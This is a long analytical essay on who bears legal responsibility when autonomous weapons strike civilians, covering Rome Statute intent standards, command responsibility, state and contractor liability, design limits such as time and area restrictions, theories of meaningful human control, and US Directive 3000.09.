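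How attacks are counted also affects what "human control" means. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the British group Article 36 with the argument that international law already requires meaningful human control over individual attacks. Control over the launch might be enough if the flight is one attack, but if it is six, someone may have to control each bomb. Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that the law assumes a discrete decision behind each attack, whereas a drone swarm is decentralized. The swarm's separate strikes do lack such a decision, but somebody still decides to launch the swarm.

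Article 57 also requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If the drone has no link to its crew, the crew cannot learn this after the launch and must rely on the judgment they made beforehand.

### The crime of attacking civilians

A commander who skimps on the checks in Article 57 has violated the Protocol but has not necessarily committed a crime. The most relevant crime is in Article 8(2)(b)(i) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC). Case Matrix Network's *Art. 8(2)(b)(i) Attacking civilians*, a reference page for war-crimes lawyers, lists what a prosecutor must prove:

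1. The conduct took place in, and was associated with, an international armed conflict.
2. The accused knew the facts that made it an armed conflict.
3. The accused directed an attack.
4. The object of the attack was civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
5. The accused intended civilians to be the object of the attack.

Under the Rome Statute, an unlawful attack can be a war crime even if nobody dies. *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) contrasts this with Additional Protocol I, under which the equivalent crime requires death or serious injury. An ICC ruling quoted by Case Matrix Network held that the crime is committed when the attack is launched.

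Gaeta argues that a commander can meet the third element even though the drone picked the target, because whoever uses the weapon directs the attack, even if the algorithm chooses wrongly. A few theorists would instead treat a robot's movements as the robot's own criminal act. But a pilot has undoubtedly directed an attack even when a defective missile veers into a village. Gaeta also mentions a Tesla driver whom an American court convicted after the car, steering itself, ran a red light and killed two people in 2019. The philosophical question of who does the killing is therefore fairly easy to answer in criminal law, but the fifth element is difficult.

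Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the default state of mind, or mens rea, required for a crime is intent and knowledge. People intend a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who launches an autonomous weapon usually knows only that a particular result may occur, not that it will.

### Four commanders

In a hypothetical case, four commanders each release the same tank-hunting drone over the same valley. Each time, the drone mistakes a bus full of villagers for an armoured carrier and destroys the bus.

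Suppose a murderous commander wants to frighten villagers into leaving, and chooses a drone because it mistakes buses for troop carriers. The resulting attack is a war crime, and using a machine is no defence. In *The Combatant's Stance*, Ohlin (2016) considers such cases uncontroversial and probably rare.

The certain commander bears the villagers no ill will and hopes to hit one last tank. But scouts have reported that the road is full of buses, and testers have warned that the drone attacks this type of bus nearly every time. This commander is probably guilty too, because the bus will be hit in the ordinary course of events. A defence lawyer could argue that near certainty is not enough. In its 2014 judgment on the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, which Case Matrix Network quotes, the ICC treated the object of an attack as part of the conduct, not as a result of it. For conduct,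 Article 30 requires that the accused meant to engage in it, and does not mention the "ordinary course of events". But the argument would probably fail, because the same judgment allows judges to infer intention from the methods used and from who the victims were.

A reckless commander launches a drone knowing there is a one in five chance that it will hit a bus, even though waiting would do no harm. Courts and scholars disagree about this case.

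The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia might well have sent the reckless commander to prison. The leading case is that of Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. As Gaeta reads the 2003 judgment, the prosecutor had to prove that the accused meant to attack, but only that he was reckless about whether the victims were civilians. A 1987 ICRC commentary, which Ohlin quotes, likewise covers someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening".

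The ICC's rules are stricter. Its Elements of Crimes, the document that spells out each offence, require the accused to have intended both to attack and to make the victims the target. Ohlin thought it unsettled whether Article 30 covers recklessness. Lawyers trained in continental Europe, unlike those trained in Britain or America, learn to treat dolus eventualis, in which a person foresees a possible result and goes ahead regardless, as a kind of intent. An ICC decision accepted dolus eventualis in 2007, but later chambers rejected it, and in 2014 the court's appeal judges required virtual certainty that the result would follow. The reckless commander would therefore probably escape this charge at the ICC.

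In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea*, Bo (2021) argues that intent should include such risk-taking, because this would better capture what is wrong with knowingly accepting that an AI-assisted attack may kill civilians. According to Gaeta, Bo thinks that unless intent covers at least the worst risk-taking, most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under the Rome Statute. A separate offence covers attacks on military targets that cause excessive civilian harm, but it applies only in wars between states and only if the accused knows that the harm will be clearly excessive.

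The careless commander never asked how often the drone makes mistakes. Carelessness is not enough for a conviction under either court's approach, and the ICRC commentary expressly excludes ordinary negligence. Gaeta treats the phrase "should have been aware" in the Galić judgment as a standard of recklessness, although it sounds like negligence. A military court at home could still punish the commander for neglect of duty.

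| Commander | What they knew about the bus | Guilty at the ICC? | Guilty under the Galić approach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Murderous | Wanted the drone to hit it | Yes | Yes |
| Certain | The drone would almost certainly hit it | Probably | Yes |
| Reckless | There was a serious risk | Probably not | Probably |
| Careless | Nothing, having never asked | No | Probably not |

Where recklessness is a crime, a commander is legally safer not asking about a weapon's error rate. Courts can limit this incentive by treating people as aware of the risk if they avoided a report because they suspected what was in it. But a prosecutor would have to prove the suspicion, and an officer who avoided a report for that reason looks much like one who was too busy to open it.

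### Certainty about a campaign

The crime also fits badly when an army launches such weapons again and again. If each launch has a 4% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, roughly the risk in the farm example, the chance that at least one of 100 launches will do so is

1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

An officer who orders all 100 launches is practically certain that some of the drones will hit civilians, but the risk in any one launch is never more than 4%. A court would almost certainly judge each launch separately. Otherwise every general in a long war would be a criminal, since some shells always go astray. As a result, an army can adopt a method that is practically certain to kill civilians by mistake without anyone having the certainty that the crime requires.

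Repetition can also help the prosecution show intent. Case Matrix Network quotes an ICC chamber as saying that using weapons with indiscriminate effects may show that an attack was directed at civilians, though not automatically. In the trial of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, judges inferred that the attackers had wanted to hit civilians because they used home-made mortars, which are hard to aim. Appeal judges later overturned most of his convictions. A commander who sends a drone back down a road where it has already destroyed four buses will find it difficult to claim that it destroyed a fifth by accident.

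### Would punishing recklessness be enough?

Bo thinks that even if courts accepted recklessness, the accused would not meet that standard either in most cases where people and machines work together. *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* (2021), the Asser Institute's summary of Bo's article, attributes this to changes in the conditions under which people think and decide. For example, an officer whose screen shows "military vehicle, 94%" may sincerely see no serious risk to accept, and automation bias can then serve as the officer's defence.

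Ohlin has a different worry, that convicting the reckless commander would mislabel the crime. National laws distinguish murder from manslaughter, but international criminal law has no equivalent of manslaughter. A court would have to either acquit the reckless commander or convict them of the same crime as someone who deliberately executes prisoners. A shorter sentence would not fully solve this, because the name of an offence also tells the public what the person did. One possibility is to convict the commander as an accomplice, but an accomplice needs a principal offender to help, and the drone cannot be one. Ohlin's better suggestion is a new, lesser offence of recklessly committing an international crime. The ICC's member states would have to adopt it, and Ohlin doubts they would.

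Heller, who thinks critics of autonomous weapons idealize human soldiers, replies that the gap exists even without these weapons. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and fires at it commits no war crime, and neither does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller considers autonomous weapons a concern only if they widen the gap, and expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

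Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, agrees that the accountability gap is old but denies that it is inevitable. The gap comes partly from laws written mainly against intended harm, and partly from governments' unwillingness to investigate unintended harm. Bo also rejects comparing human errors with machine errors, because each increasingly causes the other. The Minab strike was probably an example of this.

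Heller is right that honest mistakes are not crimes and should not be. But using a drone in place of a gunner changes what a prosecutor can prove. A gunner who hits a bus must have believed something about that bus, and a court can test the belief by asking how good the light was and whether there were children at the windows. The drone's commander had no belief about the bus, so the prosecutor can examine only what the commander thought about the drone and the road in general, which will seldom amount to more than recklessness. These weapons could therefore kill fewer civilians than soldiers do and still leave a larger share of the deaths outside the criminal law.

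According to Bo, nobody had prosecuted a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system by May 2025. She expects future cases to rely more on knowledge of risk and on failures to act. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes her example of a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead targets a bus full of civilians. If a supervisor watches this on a screen and does not press the stop button, a court can examine that failure to act. If the drone has no communications link, the supervisor cannot stop it, so there is no such failure for a court to examine.

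Courts might also blame the wrong person. Bo points to studies of aviation accidents in which pilots were still held responsible even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An officer who launches a drone is as easy to identify as a pilot, and may have had as little influence over what went wrong.

### Commanders answer for soldiers

Another doctrine, command responsibility, seems to offer a way around the problem of intent. It can make commanders guilty of crimes that their subordinates committed, even if they neither ordered nor wanted them. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom an American military commission sentenced to death for failing to control his troops in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies to military commanders who knew,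 or "should have known", that forces under their control were committing crimes and who did not do what was reasonable to prevent or punish them, so it would cover even commanders who didn't know because they were careless.

Spadaro shows why the doctrine does not fit a drone. Article 28 requires a subordinate who commits a crime. A drone can destroy a bus, but it cannot intend to attack civilians, so it cannot commit the crime. The commander must also be able to discipline offenders or hand them over to the authorities, and no commander can do that to a drone. Spadaro also goes through the signs of control that ICC judges look for, including the power to promote, remove and discipline people and to make sure that they follow orders, and several of these signs make no sense for a weapon.

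Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) take the opposite view in *Autonomous cyber weapons and command responsibility*. As Spadaro summarizes their argument, commanders can withdraw an autonomous weapon, restrict it to an area or change its task, much as they can with troops. Buchan and Tsagourias also argue that a commander can be responsible even if the subordinate is not to blame. A commander who fails to prevent an atrocity by an insane soldier has no excuse, even though the soldier does. Commanders could likewise be responsible when a machine carries out the physical part of a crime.

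The comparison with an insane soldier is clever but doesn't work. Being able to withdraw or redirect a machine doesn't make it a subordinate, since commanders can do the same with any weapon, including a howitzer. Excuses are also exceptions for beings who are normally capable of guilt, as Spadaro notes, and a machine never is. If courts accepted the argument, a commander could become a war criminal through carelessness about equipment, a result the ordinary law on attacking civilians deliberately avoids.

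Article 28 still applies to crimes committed by the people who operate the weapon. If a drone crew deliberately attacks buses and their colonel ignores it, the colonel is liable for the crew's crime. But if the crew was merely careless, they committed no crime for which the colonel could be liable.

It may also be unclear what a careful commander should have done. An Australian officer writing in 2026 for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, imagines having ninety seconds to approve a target that an ally's AI has recommended. The officer finds that no published Australian doctrine yet defines the standard for such a decision. Judges would struggle to say what this commander "should have known" if the army has not told its officers what to ask.

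### Making the state pay

In principle, states are easier to hold responsible than people. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a war responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", even if no individual soldier is guilty. The party must also pay compensation for violations where the case demands it.

The legal scholar Bérénice Boutin has argued that state responsibility breaks down for weapons in which nobody can intervene, because the link between any human's conduct and the violation becomes too weak. Gaeta answers that no such link is necessary. The armed forces are part of the state, so any attack they make with a weapon is the state's act, whatever the weapon then does. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, also finds that military AI raises no special problem for state responsibility,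 though it may for individuals. Gaeta and Pacholska seem to be right, because otherwise a government could reduce its liability by removing people's ability to intervene.

A state owes compensation only if it broke a rule, though, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks one. Gaeta thinks the ban on attacking civilians applies even if the attacker made a reasonable mistake. Others think the targeting rules implicitly permit such mistakes. On that view, the state may owe the farmer's family nothing if everyone took care. Even when there was a violation, victims can seldom sue a foreign army in any court.

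*War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) proposes a remedy modelled on tort law, the part of national law under which people pay for harm they cause, whether or not they committed a crime. An autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or shoot down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. Crootof holds that the state should then be accountable for the violation, and that no individual should face criminal punishment. The proposal would help the farmer's family only if the state also had to pay for honest mistakes. A rich state might also treat the payments as a fee for using bad weapons.

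Governments have paid in this way before, though usually late and voluntarily. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when USS Vincennes shot down their airliner eight years earlier, but it did not accept legal liability.

### Suing the manufacturer

Some of those families had already sued the US government and the companies that built the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed their case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. The government is immune from claims that arise from its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the judges held that this immunity also barred the claims against the companies. They reasoned that the law created no duty of care towards people the military attacked, even by mistake.

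American defence companies have a second protection. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine pilot who drowned because he could not open his helicopter's escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about and the government did not.

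A learned target profile might weaken this second defence, because it is difficult to argue that officials approved precise specifications for what the drone treats as a tank if nobody wrote them. A company that hid a 2% error rate would also fail the condition about warnings. But the farmer's family would still face the immunity for combat, which does not depend on the product's quality. Human Rights Watch (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the people involved in using fully autonomous weapons.

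The ICC could not try the company, because it can try only human beings. Prosecutors could charge an individual programmer, but Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, and a war crime must be connected to a particular war. Bo thinks programmers could be liable if they could foresee the crime, since their choices still control the weapon after launch. Gaeta's objection is also weaker for people who train drones during a war for use in that war, as developers in Russia and Ukraine are now doing.

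### Is existing law enough?

In November 2026, shortly before governments met in Geneva to discuss a treaty, Castellanos-Jankiewicz called for rules that "reach beyond individual human intent". These rules would place enforceable obligations on states that field unpredictable weapons and make the companies that build them liable. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that a legal system built on individual intent is inadequate when a jammed drone selects its target with nobody watching, because afterwards nobody may be able to establish even what the drone's sensors detected.

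Those who think existing law is enough reply that a weapon's operator is already responsible for using it. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* takes a more moderate view, that the person who switched the weapon on may be a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, though perhaps not if the weapon did something unpredictable.

Existing law imposes duties on commanders, makes states responsible for how their armies use these weapons, and can punish people who use them to murder. But it does not reliably punish a commander who knowingly takes an unjustified risk with other people's lives, and it gives victims almost nowhere to claim compensation. A lesser offence of recklessness and a compulsory compensation scheme would address both problems without a special theory of machine intent. Both should also cover artillery, because the same gap in the law can let an officer who recklessly shells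 a village escape conviction.

### The petrol station

The strike in Zaporizhzhia, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses to show the gap because the operators had selected no victim, could still be prosecuted under the Rome Statute as the separate crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilian objects. That crime does not require anyone to have intended the three deaths. If the operators sent the drone to a petrol station that they knew to be civilian, they committed the crime by launching it, even though the software chose the aim point and the drone hit a wall. If they gave it only an area and an instruction to find propane tanks at petrol stations, they still meant to attack objects of that kind, and a court could reasonably treat this as intent.

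The accused could argue that they believed the station was supplying the Ukrainian army, which might have made it a lawful target. The prosecutor would then have to show that they knew otherwise, and the wider campaign against petrol stations could be evidence for either side. The ICC has already issued warrants for senior Russian officers over missile attacks on Ukraine's power grid, on charges that include this crime.

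The practical obstacles are much larger than the legal ones. Russia does not recognize the ICC, and the ICC cannot hold a trial without the accused present. The victims' families can file a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the Register only records claims and does not pay them. Ukrainian courts can try Russians in their absence if investigators can find out who launched the drone.

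## What limits can keep an autonomous weapon within its user's intent?

Commanders and engineers can make wrong strikes rarer by restricting what the weapon may do once it is operating on its own. A report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross (2020) describes how experts disagreed about why restrictions are needed. Some thought better technology would gradually make them unnecessary. Others thought the laws of war will always require people to make certain judgments, however good the machine is. But both groups wanted users to control the weapon's settings and surroundings, and to have some way to intervene.

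### What it may attack

Limits on target type help when an object's appearance can differ from its status. The ICRC distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, from objects that become military only through their use, purpose or location. A tank is almost always a military object, but a civilian lorry is one only while it is serving the army. A lorry that took soldiers to the front in the morning may be carrying refugees by the afternoon. If the target profile covers only tanks, the commander's judgment about their status will probably still be true when the drone strikes. The officer who left fuel lorries out of the profile accepted this limit.

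People are the hardest targets to describe, because their status can change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. Some governments take a white flag as surrender, and others only as a request to talk.

Limiting a weapon to certain types of target does not protect a farmer whose tractor it mistakes for a tank. Engineers can also bar the weapon from striking certain places, such as the area around a hospital, but only if someone has mapped them. SIPRI doubts that settings on the weapon alone could be enough in most combat.

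### How long a judgment lasts

A commander who launches a drone into an empty square has made a judgment that was true at one moment. Suppose civilians then enter the square at random, at an average rate of six an hour. If they arrive independently of one another, the chance that nobody has entered after t hours is

e^(−6t).

| Time since someone last checked | Chance that no civilian has entered |
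| --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 61% |
| 10 minutes | 37% |
| 30 minutes | 5% |
| 2 hours | About 6 in a million |

The chance that the square is still empty halves roughly every seven minutes, so a commander who wanted to be 95% sure of it would have about 31 seconds.

The time limit runs from the last observation of the square, not from the launch. In the tractor example, the scouts had reported an hour before the drone took off. With six civilians passing through an hour, the chance that their report was still true at launch was about 1 in 400. In a desert where one person passes every ten days, a two-hour-old report would still be true 99% of the time. The right time limit therefore depends on the place, and a commander can estimate it by counting traffic.

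Limiting the weapon to a smaller area also helps. If people enter the square from all directions, halving the length of its sides roughly halves the number who enter in a given time, so the commander's judgment stays valid about twice as long.

The formula is only a rough guide. Refugees tend to travel together. If the six arrive in one minibus an hour, the chance that the square is still empty after 30 minutes is 61% instead of 5%, but a mistake would endanger six people at once. A count from a quiet day will also be too low once fighting starts.

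The drone will not necessarily attack a civilian who enters the square. If each civilian comes in a separate vehicle and the drone mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for tanks, a two-hour search of a square that was empty at launch will produce an average of 12 × 0.02 = 0.24 mistaken attacks, and a five-minute search will produce an average of 0.01.

A five-minute search, however, will probably miss the column. The crew could fly 24 short searches, but if nobody checks the square between flights, about as many civilians will be exposed as in one long search. A time limit therefore works mainly by making somebody check the square again. It also limits the harm a drone can do after the commander's purpose changes, even without a radio link. If engineers blow up the bridge at noon, a drone whose permission expires at 12:05 can do little further harm.

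### How many attacks, and among whom

A cap on the number of attacks limits how often a machine can repeat a mistake. Suppose an army sends out 20 drones whose learned profile mistakes one model of tractor for a tank, in a district where farmers own dozens of them. If the drones all leave together, they could destroy 20 tractors before anyone notices. If one drone has to strike first and a person inspects the result before the others leave, the attack takes longer, but the mistake is limited to one tractor and possibly the life of the farmer. A cap can also end an attack once it has achieved its purpose, such as destroying ten tanks, so that the drones don't look for more targets.

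Keeping civilians out of the area addresses the misclassification itself, because a weapon cannot mistake a tractor for a tank where there are no tractors. According to the ICRC, armies already use most autonomous weapons in places without civilians, or put up barriers to keep civilians out. This is much easier around a warship than around a town. But even at sea, closing an area doesn't guarantee that it is empty. The missile hit the Jagvivek inside an area that the US Navy had closed. On land, the people most likely to remain after a warning are those too old or ill to leave. Keeping civilians out also doesn't protect enemy soldiers who surrender.

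### Calling it back

The power to recall a weapon is the broadest remedy, because it lets the user respond to events that nobody foresaw. The user can call off the attack because of a ceasefire, a surrender or a school bus on the road, without anyone having to include these in a target profile.

Jamming removes the user's power to recall the drone where it matters most, in the last kilometre. The designers have to decide what the drone should do when the link fails. If it continues, the user can no longer call off the attack. If it aborts, the enemy can defeat every drone by jamming it, which few armies would accept.

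It helps to require that a drone's permission to attack be renewed regularly, so that the drone becomes harmless when its link is jammed. Jamming makes a drone more dangerous if it is designed to attack unless it receives an order to stop. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last kilometre in 36 seconds, so a permission that lasts a minute would let it finish an attack that a person had approved just before the link failed, but would not let it search for targets for two hours. However, such a drone is useless wherever the enemy jams a wide area.

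A drone can also listen for a recall order without transmitting anything, so listening need not reveal it to detectors. Its operators would have no video, but could still recall it if they learned of a ceasefire. They would have to protect the signal well, because an enemy who could imitate it could recall every drone.

If a weapon can't be recalled, the remaining option is for it to disarm itself. The ICRC traces this idea to a 1907 convention on sea mines. The convention banned floating mines that stayed dangerous for more than an hour after their users lost control of them, and torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target. Had the torpedo rule also covered missiles, and had the Exocets that hit the Atlantic Conveyor been built to it, they would have disarmed themselves after losing their lock and spared the ship.

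### Stopping when unsure

Makers of industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars already have to meet strict standards for supervision and shutdown. According to an ICRC (2019) working paper, these standards require that people be able to intervene and switch the machine off, or that the machine be fail-safe. A similar rule could require a weapon to refer doubtful targets to its operator, and not to attack them if it has no communications link.

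The weapon would then use the closeness of each match, which classification normally discards. If the threshold for a tank is 0.90, engineers could add a second one at 0.97. The drone would attack a tank that scores 0.99 and refer a tractor that scores 0.91 to its operator.

The rule works only if the weapon's confidence scores are reliable. *Meaningful Human Command* gives the example of a ground robot that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when it is looking only at cardboard cut-outs of wheels that the enemy made to deceive it. The score measures how well the picture fits what the program learned, so a good imitation raises it. A second threshold therefore catches borderline cases, but it misses those in which the learned profile gives a high score to the wrong object.

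Stopping is also not always the safe choice. A drone that does not attack leaves the civilians below it unharmed, but if a ship's automatic gun delays firing at an incoming missile, the crew may die.

### Tracking and tracing

These limits restrict the weapon, but they do not define when it is under enough human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical answer, which builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control their actions if they can respond to reasons and if the way they decide is their own. Someone acting under a phobia fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn these into two conditions for machines.

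The first condition, called tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, including when those circumstances change. For example, if the commander would hold fire with children standing beside the tank, the drone must hold fire too. Good results are not enough, because a system can produce them by responding to the wrong features. One program that was good at telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background.

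Another of their examples is less reliable. They write that during the Falklands War, a British ship's Goalkeeper, an automatic gun, classified an Argentine Exocet missile as friendly because it was made in France. The Royal Navy did not yet have Goalkeeper in 1982, so the story cannot be right as told.

Under the second condition, called tracing, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand both what it can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for its effects. Because the same person must understand both, the condition fails if the programmers know that the drone confuses tractors with tanks but think its use is the army's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but believes the drone is nearly perfect.

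Here is how a mine, a missile and a drone seem to do on the two tests:

| | Tracking | Tracing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mine | Fails. It explodes under a soldier or a child, during the war or after it | Passes at first, since the engineer knows exactly what sets it off. Years later there may be nobody who knows it is there |
| Homing missile locked on a chosen ship | Mostly passes, because little changes in a flight of a few minutes. Fails if it loses the ship and takes another | Passes if the crew knows what the seeker does after losing its target |
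| Drone searching an area | Passes only if the commander would want to hit everything there that fits the profile | Doubtful if the profile is learned, since nobody can read it |

Whether the drone is under human control depends heavily on where it flies and for how long. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can gain control by changing the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may be under control on a road with a separate cycle lane. Similarly, a crude drone may be under control if its commander sends it for five minutes over a road that holds only enemy armour, because there will be few relevant reasons it could fail to respond to.

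By the same logic, a mine in a guarded and fenced field might pass the test. Whether this is a flaw depends on how unusual a situation we consider. A child could climb the fence, and the mine would then fail the test. The theory requires a "reasonable threshold" of reliability but does not specify it, so two people could accept the theory and still disagree about the drone.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view, held by Peter Asaro among others, that a person must approve each attack shortly before it happens. They think a decision made well in advance can be enough if the weapon keeps responding to the commander's reasons. But they doubt that commanders can make such decisions at present, because commanders would have to weigh the weapon's range, its software's resistance to tampering, the people likely to be nearby and the training of its operators, on top of their ordinary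 work.

A weapon can pass both tests and still be used wrongly. If a commander chooses a drone because it cannot tell civilians from soldiers, its behavior fits the commander's reasons and the commander understands it, so the attack is controlled even though it is a crime.

A harder problem, raised in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025), is that the relevant reasons may not favour any one action. Suppose the drone finds a tank beside an occupied farmhouse. One careful commander would attack because the tank threatens a town, another would hold back because of the family inside, and both would be reasonable. Under tracking, designers must make the drone follow the relevant reasons, but here those reasons do not settle what it should do. The commander could choose a rule for such cases in advance, such as not attacking. The drone would then be following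 the commander's choice, and the commander would have to answer for having made it.

### Signing the decision beforehand

Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* proposes that commanders make such choices beforehand in an "advance control directive". The commander records what a weapon may do while it is out of contact and accepts responsibility for it. The proposal adapts the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer speak for themselves.

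The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it is suited to, the missions it may carry out, and how much risk the commander accepts. It would also specify who is responsible for what, and what records the weapon must keep. Before signing, the commander would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would slow the simulation down for a weapon that reacts in milliseconds, so that people could follow each step, and speed it up for an underwater drone that does almost nothing for weeks.

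Like a patient's consent, the commander's signature on the directive counts only if the commander was well informed. A manufacturer that hid a 2% error rate would undermine both the test report and the directive. The commander should also have to sign a new directive after every software update, since the rehearsal used a different program.

The obvious objection is that no directive foresees every situation, and Devitt supplies much of the evidence. Medical directives have often failed to improve the outcomes that matter, because a dying patient's condition changes quickly and in ways the directive did not cover. The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz thought it impossible to build a model of war that a commander could rely on at any time. At Goose Green in the Falklands, a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for British troops.

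Devitt replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to the few functions that people are able to plan for. This is reasonable for a torpedo sent to disable one ship, but less convincing for a drone over a road with mixed traffic. A doctor or relative can also work out what a patient would have wanted in a case the patient's directive doesn't mention, whereas the drone has only the text, or the part of it that engineers managed to turn into code.

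The safest directive would list the situations in which the weapon may attack and forbid attacks in all others. The weapon would still have to recognize when it was in an unlisted situation, which is as hard as knowing when to be unsure. The ICRC holds that instructions given before an attack alone are not sufficient precautions, because the law also requires attackers to do what they can to stop an attack that has become unlawful. So a directive records the commander's intent better than a button press does, but it can't replace the ability to recall the weapon.

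### Control at machine speed

Some critics doubt that any of this amounts to control. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, argues that people who work inside fast AI systems become parts of those systems instead of directing them. They tend to fall back on quick, habitual thinking, which encourages automation bias. They cannot see what data a system's proposals are based on. They could learn how the system behaves through long experience, but frequent software updates make that experience outdated.

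Human operators also have too little time. Automatic ship defences such as Phalanx complete an engagement within seconds. Schwarz quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that with a machine faster than ourselves "we may not know until too late, when to turn it off". In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs wiped about 600 points off the Dow Jones share index within minutes, and investigators needed years to work out why. Schwarz still thinks the idea of meaningful human control is useful in law to preserve some minimum of human involvement, but doubts that it can secure a morally meaningful decision.

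This is a strong argument against relying on a person to stop or approve attacks at machine speed. It is weaker against limits that people set before launch, since a small area and a short time restrict a fast weapon as well as a slow one. The fastest weapons are often the easiest to limit beforehand. Phalanx, for example, has to react in seconds, but it fires at incoming missiles, usually over open sea.

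The tank-hunting drone has no such need for speed. It may circle for two hours, so it could wait thirty seconds for an answer if it had a working link. If an army builds it to strike at once, the army has chosen to leave no time for a human decision. It may have good reasons, because a tank can reach cover in thirty seconds and the enemy's drones may not wait.

Schwarz's point about understanding is harder to answer because it also applies before the launch. A commander can set the size of the square and the time limit without knowing how the drone recognizes a tank. But to judge whether those limits are tight enough, the commander needs to know how often the drone makes mistakes and what kinds it makes.

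## What do military rules require a human to decide?

Few commanders could find out for themselves how often a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank, so armies leave that to testers and senior officials, who work under written rules. The same rules set out what the commander must still decide. The best known is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It is an internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

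### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive's central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary doesn't define "appropriate" or "human judgment". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the US government explained that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that people can exercise judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. The commander who picks the square, the two hours and the type of target has made several such decisions before the drone takes off.

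So the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, whose experiments on automation bias appear above, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

Even people inside the department get this wrong. In 2021 a US Army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human to authorize the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* said he was "simply wrong", and the 2023 revision did not add such a requirement. In June 2026 a defence official made much the same mistake in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been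 in the loop". The directive includes an approval process for weapons that need no operator after activation, though the official may have meant only that a human is involved somewhere.

The directive requires the weapon to keep its attacks within a time and a geographic area "consistent with commander and operator intentions". This is the closest the directive comes to projected intent, but these intentions concern when and where the weapon may attack, so a drone that destroys a tractor within those limits has complied with the clause.

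Other clauses do cover the tractor. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that the weapon's users did not mean to target. Engineers must reduce the risk of this to an acceptable level, but they need not minimize it, since that would mean building a weapon that never attacked anything. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions and test any later changes, so the contractor who updated the farm drone's software the night before the attack would probably have broken the American rules.

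The directive also adopts the department's principles for AI, one of which requires the ability to deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Read strictly, this principle would exclude a drone without a radio link. But the directive treats "operator-supervised" weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon, which implies that others may operate unsupervised.

### This column or any tank

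The directive sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons than for semi-autonomous ones. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects a "specific target group" and leaves the weapon to pick a target from it. The group must be a particular one, such as a formation of tanks or a flotilla of ships, rather than a type of tank.

If the commander has seen the armoured column and sends the drone to attack it, the drone is semi-autonomous, even though it picks which tank to hit. The same drone is autonomous if the commander sends it to attack any tank in the square. The anti-ship missile that Sparrow describes, which picks the most valuable ship in a group, can also count as semi-autonomous if its users selected that group.

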